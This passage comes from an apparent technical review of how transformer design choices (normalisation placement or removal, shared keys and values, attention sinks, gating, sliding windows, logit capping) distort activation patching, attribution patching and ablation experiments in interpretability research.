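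Baroni and colleagues measured the 49% error on the logit of the correct token, whereas most patching experiments use a logit difference. Any constant that the model adds to every logit affects the error for a single logit but cancels in a difference. The error for logit differences is therefore probably smaller than 49%, though the experiment doesn't show how much smaller.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

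Baroni and colleagues also tried to get rid of the division altogether. They replaced $\sigma$ with a constant $\bar\sigma$, its average over the tokens of a batch:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta .$$

This layer is linear apart from a constant shift, so it can be folded entirely into the weights. Unlike a scale frozen for one prompt, $\bar\sigma$ is the same for every input, and the result is a different model. In an earlier version of the work on GPT-2 small, Heimersheim found that replacing every normalisation layer at once damaged the model beyond recovery. Its next-token prediction loss either became NaN or stayed far above 20, compared with about 3 for the original.

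The remedy is to replace one layer at a time and train a little after each replacement. In GPT-2 small, the procedure runs as follows, with about half a million tokens of web text per step:

1. From step 20, replace the normalisation before each MLP, one layer every two steps.
2. From step 44, do the same for the input to each attention layer's queries and keys.
3. From step 68, do the same for the input to the values, one layer every three steps.
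4. At step 104, replace the final normalisation, then train until step 300.

The values need the longest gaps between removals, because removing their normalisation destabilised training most often. Baroni and colleagues also added a term to the training loss that penalises differences in scale between token positions. Without this term, the method worked on GPT-2 small but failed on larger models.

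The table gives the loss on held-out web text. The fair comparison is with a model that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorm, because extra training on web text alone lowers the loss on web text. The last column uses the Pile, a different mix of text, filtered to remove tokens that never occurred in the training data. The comparison there is with the better of the two models that kept LayerNorm.

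| Model | Original | Trained further, with LayerNorm | Trained further, without | Increase | Increase on filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Heimersheim estimated that a loss increase of 0.05 in GPT-2 small is about equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters. That is tolerable in a research model, though it would be a lot for a commercial one. Training for longer did not eliminate the increase. GPT-2 XL has 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but needed only 2.6 times as many training tokens.

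Without normalisation, GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130 on the unfiltered Pile, against 2.4 for the original. Three documents out of 10,000 caused the difference. Each contained a character or combination that the web text lacked, such as a tab after a line break, and from that point on the loss on single tokens reached into the millions. Elsewhere the two models performed alike. A normalised model cannot fail in quite this way, because its final normalisation layer divides out the length of the residual stream before the logits are computed.

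### Better attribution, but not better attribution patching

Removing LayerNorm left no scale to change, so direct logit attribution and the direct effect became the same calculation. The error for GPT-2 small fell from 49% to 0%, as it had to algebraically. Further training alone did not reduce the error, which was 58% in the control model that kept LayerNorm.

Attribution patching was the more interesting test. LayerNorm's output does not change when the whole stream is multiplied by a positive number, so the gradient is zero in the direction of the stream itself. If a patch moves the stream mostly along that direction, the gradient misses most of the change. Nanda called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity", and many researchers blamed it for the poor estimates that attribution patching gives on the residual stream. The four-entry example shows that neither the ordinary gradient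 nor a gradient with the scale held constant is reliable:

| Patch to A | True change | Ordinary gradient | Gradient with scale held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 0 | −0.80 | −0.19 | −1.20 |
| 6 → 15 | −0.09 | +0.29 | +1.80 |

Baroni and colleagues ran activation patching and attribution patching on GPT-2 small, its counterpart without LayerNorm, and the control model, using 480 prompts from the names task. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching does badly. For each layer, they summed attribution patching's absolute errors over token positions and subtracted the LayerNorm-free model's total from the control's. The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so removing LayerNorm made no measurable difference.

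This null result rules out the simple fix of searching a LayerNorm-free model with gradients alone and trusting the ranking. Most of the error must come from attention, the MLPs, or their interaction, which fits the saturated softmax that Kramár and colleagues found and the curvature that Zhang and Wang measured. But the result covers only one task, in the smallest GPT-2, at one kind of site. The LayerNorm-free model also had several hundred steps of extra training, so its other parts may have become more curved to compensate for losing LayerNorm.

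*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) improves on attribution patching by changing only the backward pass. It holds the normalisation scale and the attention patterns constant there, replaces the slope of each MLP activation function with the ratio of its output to its input, and halves the gradient through gated products. On the names task in GPT-2 large, these changes raised the correlation between estimated and true effects of MLP outputs from 0.006 to 0.956, with a smaller gain for attention outputs. Because *RelP* applies all the rules together, the result does not show how much each one contributed, but the null result in GPT-2 small makes it unlikely that the normalisation rule produced most of the gain.

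### Neurons that work through the scale

Freezing the scale assumes that the model has not learned to use it. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that violate this assumption. These neurons are in the last MLP layer and have large output weights, but they barely favour any token over another. Their outputs lie almost entirely in a part of the residual stream that the unembedding matrix maps close to zero, which spans about a dozen of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small.

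A vector written to the null space of the unembedding matrix adds nothing to the logits directly, but it increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides everything by a larger number. If a neuron raises this scale by 20%, a logit difference of 3 between two candidates becomes 2.5. If these are the only candidates, the leading candidate's probability falls from 95% to 92%, while the ranking stays the same.

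Stolfo and colleagues tested whether some neurons affect the loss by changing the final normalisation scale. They set each neuron to its average value and measured the change in loss twice, once with the scale free to change and once with it held fixed. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed greatly for six confidence neurons, and in some cases the effect with a fixed scale was only a small fraction of the total. The team found confidence neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. Direct logit attribution holds the final scale fixed by design, so it misses the part of these neurons' effect that passes through the scale, as does any patch that holds the scale fixed.

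The LayerNorm-free models confirm that confidence neurons affect the output through LayerNorm. In GPT-2 medium, the same three neurons rank highest among confidence neurons before and after LayerNorm is removed, and their weights are similar. In the original model, setting all three to their average activations lowers the entropy of the output, a measure of how spread out the predictions are, by more than 3%, but changes the loss by only 0.1%. The same intervention changes neither in the LayerNorm-free model.

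The LayerNorm-free models are also overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. In GPT-2 XL, the calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025. Losing the confidence neurons explains at most part of this. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three neurons in the control version of GPT-2 small, its entropy matched the LayerNorm-free model's, but a loss gap of 0.06 remained. Extra training makes GPT-2 XL more confident even when it keeps LayerNorm, so some of the overconfidence may be unrelated to normalisation.

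Heimersheim concluded from his first results that freezing the scale "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". Baroni and colleagues go further, writing that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. Their experiments support a narrower claim, that a model can learn to do without LayerNorm with a small loss in performance. The original GPT-2 medium does use its final LayerNorm to regulate confidence, since removing LayerNorm breaks that regulation. Heimersheim leaves open whether a circuit found in the LayerNorm-free model also exists in the original.

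### Removal after GPT-2

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, give a reason why the final layer is the hard one to remove. If the final normalisation ignores the length of the last vector $h$, then lengthening $h$ cannot change the loss $\ell$, so $\nabla_h\ell\cdot h=0$ and training has no reason to make it longer. Without that layer, once the right token leads every other by a margin $m>0$ and has probability $p$,

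$$\nabla_h \ell\cdot h\;\le\;-(1-p)\,m\;<\;0,$$

so training can always lower the loss a little more by lengthening $h$, which makes all the logits larger and the model more confident. They saw logits grow quickly when they removed the final layer without a substitute. This may be part of why the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 models are overconfident. Baroni and colleagues' extra loss term evens out the scale between positions but does not tie it to any fixed value.

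Kanavalau and colleagues mix the normalised branch with a fixed linear map,

$$g\,\frac{h}{r(h)}\odot\gamma+(1-g)\,c\,h\odot\tilde\gamma,$$

and lower the gate $g$ smoothly from 1 to 0, in all the chosen layers at once. They tried this while training small models from scratch on children's stories. The models had 1 to 30 million parameters, with RMSNorm, rotary positions and gated MLPs as in Llama. Removing every normalisation except the final one raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. Removing the final one as well raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%, with a loss term that pins the scale to a fixed target, and one run in the 9-million-parameter group came out so badly that they left it out of the average.

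On GPT-2, a method that removed every LayerNorm except the final one matched or beat the one-layer-at-a-time method in the three smaller sizes, but did slightly worse in XL. On the unfiltered Pile, its XL model scored 2.53, or 2.65 with the final LayerNorm also removed, while the earlier LayerNorm-free XL had averaged 130.

Keeping only the final normalisation layer is a compromise for patching. A patch to one head no longer changes the scale at which later heads and MLPs read the residual stream, and confidence neurons can still affect the output through the final normalisation layer. Direct logit attribution is still approximate, but there is only one scale left to freeze. Kanavalau and colleagues aimed to make models faster and measured a speed-up of up to 18%. The effect on patching remains to be tested.

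In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) trained a model of GPT-2 small's size with piecewise-linear attention weights and MLP activations, aiming for circuits whose behaviour a computer can prove. Removing all 25 LayerNorms then increased the loss by a further 0.0087. Without a final normalisation, if no entry of the last state changes by more than $\epsilon$, the answer $y$ keeps a higher logit than another token $t$ as long as its original lead exceeds $\epsilon\,\|u_y-u_t\|_1$, where $u_y$ and $u_t$ are the two tokens' unembedding vectors. In a much smaller model with a piecewise-linear substitute for LayerNorm, the prover could not resolve 64 of the 128 inputs on each of two tasks. It resolved all of them in a version with no normalisation.

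These studies cover other architectures only at small scale. The largest model in any of them is GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Kanavalau and colleagues say their results do not establish that the method carries over to pre-training models with billions of parameters.

### Where the normalisation sits

GPT-2 normalises what each layer reads (pre-norm). The 2017 transformer normalised the stream after each addition (post-norm), which Kanavalau and colleagues describe as less stable in training. A newer design, Peri-LN, normalises both what a layer reads and what it writes. With $F$ for an attention or MLP layer and $N$ for normalisation, the three updates are:

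| Placement | Update | What a patch to one head rescales |
|---|---|---|
| Before the layer (pre-norm) | $x+F(N(x))$ | What every later layer reads, and the final logits |
| After the addition (post-norm) | $N(x+F(x))$ | The stream itself, including everything earlier layers wrote |
| Around the layer (Peri-LN) | $x+N(F(N(x)))$ | What every later layer reads, the final logits, and the output of the other heads in the same layer |

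Only pre-norm fully preserves the sum that makes patching convenient. In post-norm, ignoring $\gamma$ and $\beta$, the output of layer $k$ has been divided by the product $\sigma_k\sigma_{k+1}\cdots\sigma_n$ of the scales from that layer onward by the end of the network. Direct logit attribution therefore has to freeze all of these scales, whereas in pre-norm it freezes only one. In the third design, each head's output is divided by a scale that depends on all the heads in its layer, so patching one head changes what the other heads add to the stream even though their own computations are unchanged.

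### Tanh in place of normalisation

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, dropped the statistics altogether. They noticed that LayerNorm, plotted over many tokens, maps inputs to outputs along an S-shaped curve, and replaced it with

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is one learned number per layer. They trained Llama models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each, once with RMSNorm and once with DyT (Dynamic Tanh). The final losses differed by at most 0.01 and the average scores on 15 standard tasks were identical. The language models did need an extra learned scale after the embedding and a different starting value for $\alpha$.

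DyT applies tanh to each entry separately, so a patch that changes one entry of the stream leaves the others as they were. In the four-entry example, B's contribution would stay the same whatever A did. But two components that write to the same entry now interfere. If each writes 1 and $\alpha=1$, either alone gives $\tanh(1)=0.76$, and the two together give 0.96, not 1.52. In a real model nearly every component writes to nearly every entry, so the contributions still aren't additive, and there is no single scale to freeze. Baroni and colleagues prefer their linear replacement for this reason. DyT does greatly reduce the compute needed for some calculations. *SCALAR* (2025), a study of how learned features interact, used it because the derivatives of an MLP block with LayerNorm would have taken too much compute.

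Tanh also saturates, and a patch or gradient has almost no effect on entries on the flat part of its curve. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, found 49% of entries there in GPT-2-style models trained on 1 million tokens and 23% after 118 million. In a model with 64 million parameters, DyT lowered validation loss by 27.3% on the small dataset, where it prevented memorisation, and raised it by 18.8% on the large one. Two of six Llama-style runs failed to train, which Verma traced to the gated MLPs. His runs used fewer than two training tokens per parameter, while Zhu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had nearly 30, so the results do not contradict each other. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) replaces tanh with the similar error function and reports better results than LayerNorm, RMSNorm or DyT on images, speech and DNA. The error function also acts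 on each entry separately, so it has the same consequences for a patch.

The cleanest option for an interpretability researcher is a model trained without normalisation. Elhage and colleagues trained small models like this to work out the mathematics of circuits, and TinyModel, a four-layer network trained on children's stories, also has no normalisation. In 2024, Heimersheim described such tiny networks as the only language transformers without LayerNorm available before his own. Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from already trained models because they expect training without it from the start to work only for small models.

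## Attention heads and shared keys and values

Normalisation links components through a common scale, but many newer attention layers link heads more directly by having several of them read the same keys and values. How this affects an experiment depends on which part of a head the experimenter swaps.

### The parts of a head

For a single head $i$ at token position $t$, the attention formula becomes

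$$o^i_t = \Big(\sum_p A^i_{tp}\, v^i_p\Big) W_O^i, \qquad A^i_{tp} = \mathrm{softmax}_p\!\left(\frac{q^i_t\cdot k^i_p}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

TransformerLens has hooks, places where code can read or overwrite a value, for every quantity in this formula. Each swap tests something different.

| Swapped value | What changes | What a large effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Output $o^i_t$ | Everything the head writes at $t$ | The head carries the difference between the prompts |
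| Pattern $A^i$ | Where the head copies from | The difference is in where the head attends |
| Value $v^i_p$ | What the head copies from $p$ | The difference is in the content at $p$ |
| Query $q^i_t$ | Attention from $t$ to all earlier tokens | The difference is in what position $t$ searches for |
| Key $k^i_p$ | Attention to $p$ from all later tokens | The difference is in how well $p$ matches later searches |

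An attention head multiplies its pattern $A$ by its values $v$, so the effects of patching each one separately need not add up to the effect of patching both. If patching both changes $A$ by $\Delta A$ and $v$ by $\Delta v$, the output changes by $\Delta A\,v + A\,\Delta v + \Delta A\,\Delta v$. Patching only the pattern gives the first term and patching only the values gives the second, so neither patch includes the third.

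The choice of prompts determines which swaps can have an effect. In the Mary and John example, the two prompts differ only at the second mention of a name. Earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the keys and values at the first "Mary" and the first "John" are identical in both runs, and swapping them does nothing. If a name mover head shifts its attention from one of these tokens to the other, its query must have changed. To test what the head copies, the experimenter needs a second prompt with different names at the start.

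Code can also swap the wrong values. The heads' results sit side by side in one vector until the output matrix $W_O$ mixes them, after which no slice belongs to a single head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code. To remove one head of GPT-2 small, the code zeroed 64 of the 768 entries in the attention layer's output after $W_O$. On a task of copying a four-word sequence, the resulting scores for the model's 144 heads were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.057$) with the scores from zeroing each head's own slice before $W_O$. The five highest-scoring heads under each method did not overlap.

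### Fast attention code

Most software lets experimenters swap queries, keys, values and outputs because it computes them as separate arrays. The attention pattern is harder to access. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, a guide to its model library, explains that basic attention code builds the whole attention matrix in memory, while optimised versions such as FlashAttention work through it in small blocks. For a 10,000-token prompt in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers of 12 heads, the full patterns would take about 67 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

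Fast attention code never stores the attention pattern, so an analysis tool has to recompute it from the queries and keys or run slower code. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a library that runs the slower code. The library finds the pattern through the name of a variable inside Hugging Face's code, so a new release that renames the variable can break it. Hugging Face also changed the output format of its Qwen and Llama layers, which made many interpretability experiments go wrong without an error message.

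An experimenter can also write a new attention function that records or replaces the pattern. *Induction Heads in Gemma 2B* (2024), a tutorial for Google's Penzai library, inserts an extra step right after the softmax. The Hugging Face library doesn't build an attention mask for a custom function unless the experimenter registers one. Tokens may then attend to later tokens, which they couldn't do during training, so the results may not apply to the original model.

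TransformerLens used to avoid such problems by rewriting every model in its own code, which could introduce differences from the original. Since version 3.0, it has attached its hooks to the Hugging Face models instead (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). It also no longer folds normalisation into the weights by default, so an old script may give different attributions unless the user turns on a compatibility mode.

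### Sharing keys and values

While a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several query heads share one set. With $h$ query heads and $n_{\text{kv}}$ key-value heads, head $i$ computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{g(i)}^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)V_{g(i)}, \qquad g(i)=\lfloor i/r\rfloor,\quad r=\frac{h}{n_{\text{kv}}}.$$

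Setting $n_{\text{kv}}=h$ gives multi-head attention, and setting $n_{\text{kv}}=1$ gives multi-query attention, in which all heads share one set of keys and values (TensorFlow, *tf.keras.layers.GroupQueryAttention*). Some Llama 3 models have 8 key-value heads for 32 query heads, which cuts the memory for keys and values to a quarter, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads per layer. Query heads 0 to 5 share the first key-value head, and query heads 6 to 11 share the second. Patching one token's key in the second key-value head changes the attention patterns of all six query heads that use it. Patching the token's value doesn't change those patterns, but it changes what all six heads copy from that token. A large effect from either patch therefore shows that at least one of the six heads matters, but not which one.

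An experimenter can still patch query heads separately when they share keys and values. Each query head has its own query, attention pattern and slice of $W_O$, so the experimenter can patch its output alone. *Counting Circuits* (2026) isolates single heads through their slices of $W_O$ in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 28 heads per layer. The experimenter can also patch keys and values for one query head at a time. By default, TransformerLens stores one copy per key-value head and duplicates it only when computing patterns and outputs. A setting makes the copies earlier, so the experimenter can patch the key that one query head reads without changing it for the others in its group.

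The setting also changes what a head number means. Without the early copies, "key 1" in Qwen2.5-1.5B is the key that query heads 6 to 11 share. With them, it is the key that query head 1 reads. If two studies report patching "one head", one may have changed a single query head and the other six.

### Latent attention

DeepSeek's models use another way to save memory, multi-head latent attention. The model compresses the stream at each token into one short vector $c$ and stores that:

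$$c=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_{D}\,x),\qquad v^i=W_{UV}^i\,c,\qquad k^i=\big[\,W_{UK}^i\,c\;;\;\mathrm{RoPE}(W_{KR}^i\,x)\,\big].$$

Each head expands $c$ with its own matrices, so the heads do not share identical keys and values as heads in a group do. The second part of the key encodes position with rotary embeddings and is computed directly from the stream $x$. So swapping $c$ at one token changes every head's values and the content part of every head's key, but not the position part. Computing $c$ also involves a normalisation scale, so patching one component rescales what the others contribute to $c$.

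S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 114-million-parameter model of this kind and tested how much a simple classifier could read from $c$. The classifier identified whether a token referred to a story character with 95.5% accuracy from either $c$ or the full stream. It identified the token's approximate position with 21.7% accuracy from $c$ and 37.2% from the stream. The researchers conclude that $c$ carries only content, but 21.7% is more than three times the 6.25% expected by chance.

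All five of the model's induction heads were in layer 12. S and colleagues suspect that the shared vector causes this clustering, though they had only one training run and no matched multi-head model for comparison. They added noise to the input, measured how much $c$ changed in each layer, and multiplied this by the drop in the probability of the right token. This shows where the noise affects $c$, but because they did not patch $c$, it does not show whether restoring it would recover the right answer.

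### Do shared keys and values concentrate circuits?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that a shared key-value head is a bottleneck that makes a model easier to analyse. He compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. He ablated heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to remove 80% of the model's performance. The tasks were the names task, predicting the next token in repeated random sequences, and recalling facts with one-token answers. He tested recall on the facts that each model knew, and separately on the facts that all three models in its family knew.

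| Model | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts the model knows | Facts the family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | >20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-160M could not do the repeated-sequence task, so its figure for that task means little. For facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's table gives one ablation but its text gives eight, and the paper does not explain the difference.

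In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts was in layer 0. Ablating all the attention heads in that layer cut factual accuracy by 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model, but only by 36.4% in the 0.5B model. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition with scale, though the evidence comes from three models.

The ablation counts for Qwen and Pythia are not directly comparable because, as Venkatesh points out, ablating one key-value head removes every query head that shares it. In each of the three Qwen models, the five highest-scoring heads for names belong to one group (heads 6 to 10 of layer 0 in Qwen2.5-1.5B). One ablation in Qwen therefore removes six or seven query heads, while the two to five ablations in Pythia remove two to five. Measured in query heads, the names circuit is no more concentrated in Qwen. On repeated sequences, Qwen's two to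 six ablations could remove from 6 to 42 query heads, depending on how many groups they cover, compared with 22 and 28 in the larger Pythia models. A clear gap remains only for facts, where most of the Pythia counts are between 36 and 135.

Damaging layer 0 may also impair the model generally, because all later layers read its output. The names task and factual recall have little else in common. Huang's results show that early heads can dominate a ranking even when heads don't share keys and values. In GPT-2 small, four of the five most important heads for copying were in layers 0 and 1. Ablating the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. But ablating them also hurt an unrelated arithmetic task, and the evidence that they mattered more for copying was weak ($p=0.078$, and $0.274$ in a larger run).

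As a control, Venkatesh ablated heads in the middle layers, which did no harm and sometimes helped. This shows that ablation isn't harmful everywhere, but a control for layer 0 would have to be in layer 0. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) proposes such a test for vision models, which measures how much effect any change of the same size at the same place would have. It would also be useful to ablate the same key-value head and measure the loss on ordinary text.

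Venkatesh also reports that Qwen's circuits stay the same on easy and hard facts, while Pythia's shift. But the 230 facts that all the Qwen models answered correctly make up 70% to 86% of each model's correct answers, so the two tests mostly used the same questions. The 84 facts that all the Pythia models answered correctly make up only 24% of Pythia-6.9B's correct answers. They make up 92% of Pythia-160M's, and its result, like Qwen's, did not change.

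The two families also differ in training data, tokeniser, normalisation and activation function, and Venkatesh gave them differently worded factual questions. He considers shared keys and values the simplest explanation but says testing it would require matched models. A result from Mistral-v0.3 7B, which also uses grouped-query attention, is evidence against this explanation. Function vectors for country capitals needed hundreds of heads in that model, although the experiment measured something other than the effect of ablation.

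Suitable models are feasible to train. For *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a study of attention gates, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models that differed only in their number of key-value heads. Both had 15 billion parameters and 32 query heads per layer, but one had 4 key-value heads and the other had 8. The model with 8 had a lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error (5.979 versus 6.026). Qiu and colleagues compared the models' performance but not their circuits. Running Venkatesh's test on a pair like this would be a much stronger experiment.

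### Attention sinks

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, even when no token is relevant. Heads usually put the excess attention on the first token, and researchers call this token an attention sink. In Qiu and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter baseline model, the first token received 46.7% of attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

The strength of sinks varies between models. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, measured the share of attention that heads in roughly the last ten layers gave to their most-attended token. The median, converted from the paper's log-odds, was about 91% in Qwen3-8B, 76% to 81% in two 7-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families, and 56% in Olmo-3 7B. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) varied head size in otherwise matched models and found that sinks became steadily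 stronger as the dimension of each head rose from 8 to 128.

The first token's value vector is usually small, so a head that attends to it writes almost nothing. Let $A_{t0}$ be the weight on the first token, and let $b_{tp}=A_{tp}/(1-A_{t0})$ be the share of the remaining attention that goes to token $p$. The head's output is then

$$o_t=\Big(A_{t0}\,v_0+(1-A_{t0})\sum_{p>0} b_{tp}\,v_p\Big)W_O ,$$

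where the first term is close to zero. The sink's weight works as a volume control for everything else. Suppose that a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, 6% to "Mary" and 4% to "John", and that a patch changes these weights to 20%, 48% and 32%. The head still prefers "Mary" to "John" by three to two, but its output is now eight times as large. An experimenter who sees a large effect from swapping the pattern may conclude that the head found a different word, when it only became more active. Reporting $A_{t0}$ and $b_{tp}$ separately avoids this mistake.

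Attention sinks also explain why swapping and removing can give different results. The first token can attend only to itself, so if two prompts start with the same token, its activations are identical in both runs and swapping them has no effect. Removing the token, however, can severely degrade the model's predictions. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model's perplexity rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out of its memory, and recovered when the researchers kept four of them.

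If the prompts begin with different words, patching the first token changes both the word and the attention sink. Starting both prompts with the same special token prevents this. TransformerLens adds a start token by default, even for models trained without one.

The first token is not always the only sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) recommends looking for tokens that receive a high attention weight but have a small value vector. Punctuation marks can also attract a lot of attention, but the logic-puzzle experiments on GPT-2 showed that they are not necessarily empty, because they often collect information from the words before them.

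Sinks often come with massive activations, a few entries of the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that these activations appear abruptly in a single layer. They can distort mean ablation. If one entry is 1,000 at the first token of a prompt and near zero at the other 99, its average over positions is about 10, a value that occurs at no position. Averaging each position separately avoids this. Heads that put nearly all their attention on a sink have a saturated softmax, which makes gradient estimates of their effects unreliable.

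### Gated attention

Gated attention gives a head a direct way to write nothing. It multiplies the head's result by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the stream at the same position:

$$z^i_t=\Big(\sum_p A^i_{tp}\,v^i_p\Big)\odot\sigma\big(W_G^i\,x_t\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $W_G^i$ contains the learned gate weights. Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants, including these in their 15-billion-parameter model:

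| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation, average over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On the output, one number per entry | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On the output, one number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On the output, same gate for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the output, same gate for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |

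The attention sink almost disappears only if each head has its own gate and that gate depends on the attending token. Gating the values shrinks the massive activations to about an eighth of their size but leaves much of the sink in place, so sinks do not require massive activations.

Other results are mixed. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) finds that gating also suppresses the sink in Pythia-410M. But Rizwan and colleagues trained four matched models with about a million parameters each, and gating did not remove the sink. Changing only the training objective removed almost all of it. Their models may be too small to show the effect of gating. They also report that the softmax attention layers of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, combine a gate with latent attention.

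The pattern of a gated head shows more clearly which tokens it reads, because little attention goes to the sink. But a head may attend strongly to "Mary" while its gate is near zero, and then it copies almost nothing. This must be common, since the average gate value in Qiu and colleagues' best model was 0.116. The experimenter therefore needs to swap the gate separately from the pattern and the values. A method that makes attention linear by freezing the pattern also has to freeze the gate, because the output multiplies the gate by the values and both depend on the residual stream.

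Gating may make zero ablation more natural, because gated heads routinely produce outputs close to zero and later layers are trained on those outputs. In an ungated model, a head rarely or never outputs exactly zero. Comparing zero and mean ablation in gated and ungated models trained the same way would test this prediction.

### Sliding windows

Some models limit how far back a head can attend. With a window of $w$ tokens, a position can attend only to itself and the $w-1$ tokens before it. TensorFlow lists Mistral and Phi-3 among the models that use this design. Patching a key or value further back than that has no direct effect on the head's output at that position. Information can still cross the distance if successive layers copy it to later tokens. With a window of 256, information from the first token of a 1,000-token prompt needs at least four layers to reach the last one.

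In a model with sliding-window attention, a sweep over layers and positions will show the effect moving through intermediate tokens, even if those tokens have nothing to do with the task. The window also prevents later tokens from attending to the first token, so heads at those positions cannot use it as an attention sink. Short prompts that fit inside the window avoid both problems, but then the experiment provides little evidence about how the model handles long prompts.

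## Capped logits and normalised queries and keys

A head's softmax saturates when one attention score far exceeds the rest. Scores can also keep growing and make training unstable, so many recent models limit them with a cap or by fixing the lengths of queries and keys. A few models also cap the final logits, which most patching experiments use to measure their results.

Soft-capping squeezes a number smoothly into the range from $-c$ to $c$:

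$$\psi(x) = c\,\tanh(x/c).$$

Small numbers pass through almost unchanged, and large ones flatten near $c$. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) gives a cap of 50 for the attention scores in every layer and 30 for the final logits.

Gemma 3 normalises queries and keys instead of capping attention scores as Gemma 2 does, and the documentation for Google's Gemma library lists no cap on the final logits for the version with 4 billion parameters. Gemma 4 keeps the normalised queries and keys and restores the final-logit cap of 30, though the architecture section of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) does not mention the cap. Researchers still often use Gemma 2, partly because Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released an open set of sparse autoencoders for it, which are networks that break activations down into features.

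### The same gap at different heights

The final cap shrinks the gap between two logits by an amount that depends on their size. The last column assumes that the two tokens are the only candidates.

| Raw logits | Capped logits | Raw gap | Capped gap | Probability of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 9.6 and 5.0 | 5 | 4.7 | 99% |
| 25 and 20 | 20.5 and 17.5 | 5 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 45 and 40 | 27.2 and 26.1 | 5 | 1.1 | 74% |

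The cap never changes the order of the logits, so the model's top answer stays the same. But a constant added to both raw logits no longer cancels in the logit difference, and this cancellation is what made the metric useful. If a component raises the raw logits from 20 and 15 to 25 and 20, the capped difference falls from 3.6 to 3.0, so the component appears to work against the right answer even though it raises both logits equally.

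Capping the logits also changes recovery scores. Suppose the clean run has raw logits of 25 for the right answer and 20 for the wrong one, and the corrupted run has the reverse. A patch that produces raw logits of 10 and 5 restores the raw gap exactly, but its recovery score on the capped logits is 129%.

Direct logit attribution measures contributions to the raw logits, so its results can differ from those of an ablation measured after the cap. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to the right answer's raw logit. Removing that contribution lowers the capped logit difference by 1.8 if the raw logits of the right and wrong answers are 10 and 5, but by only 1.1 if they are 25 and 20. In the second case, the usual formula for self-repair would give 0.9 of compensation, although no later component had changed.

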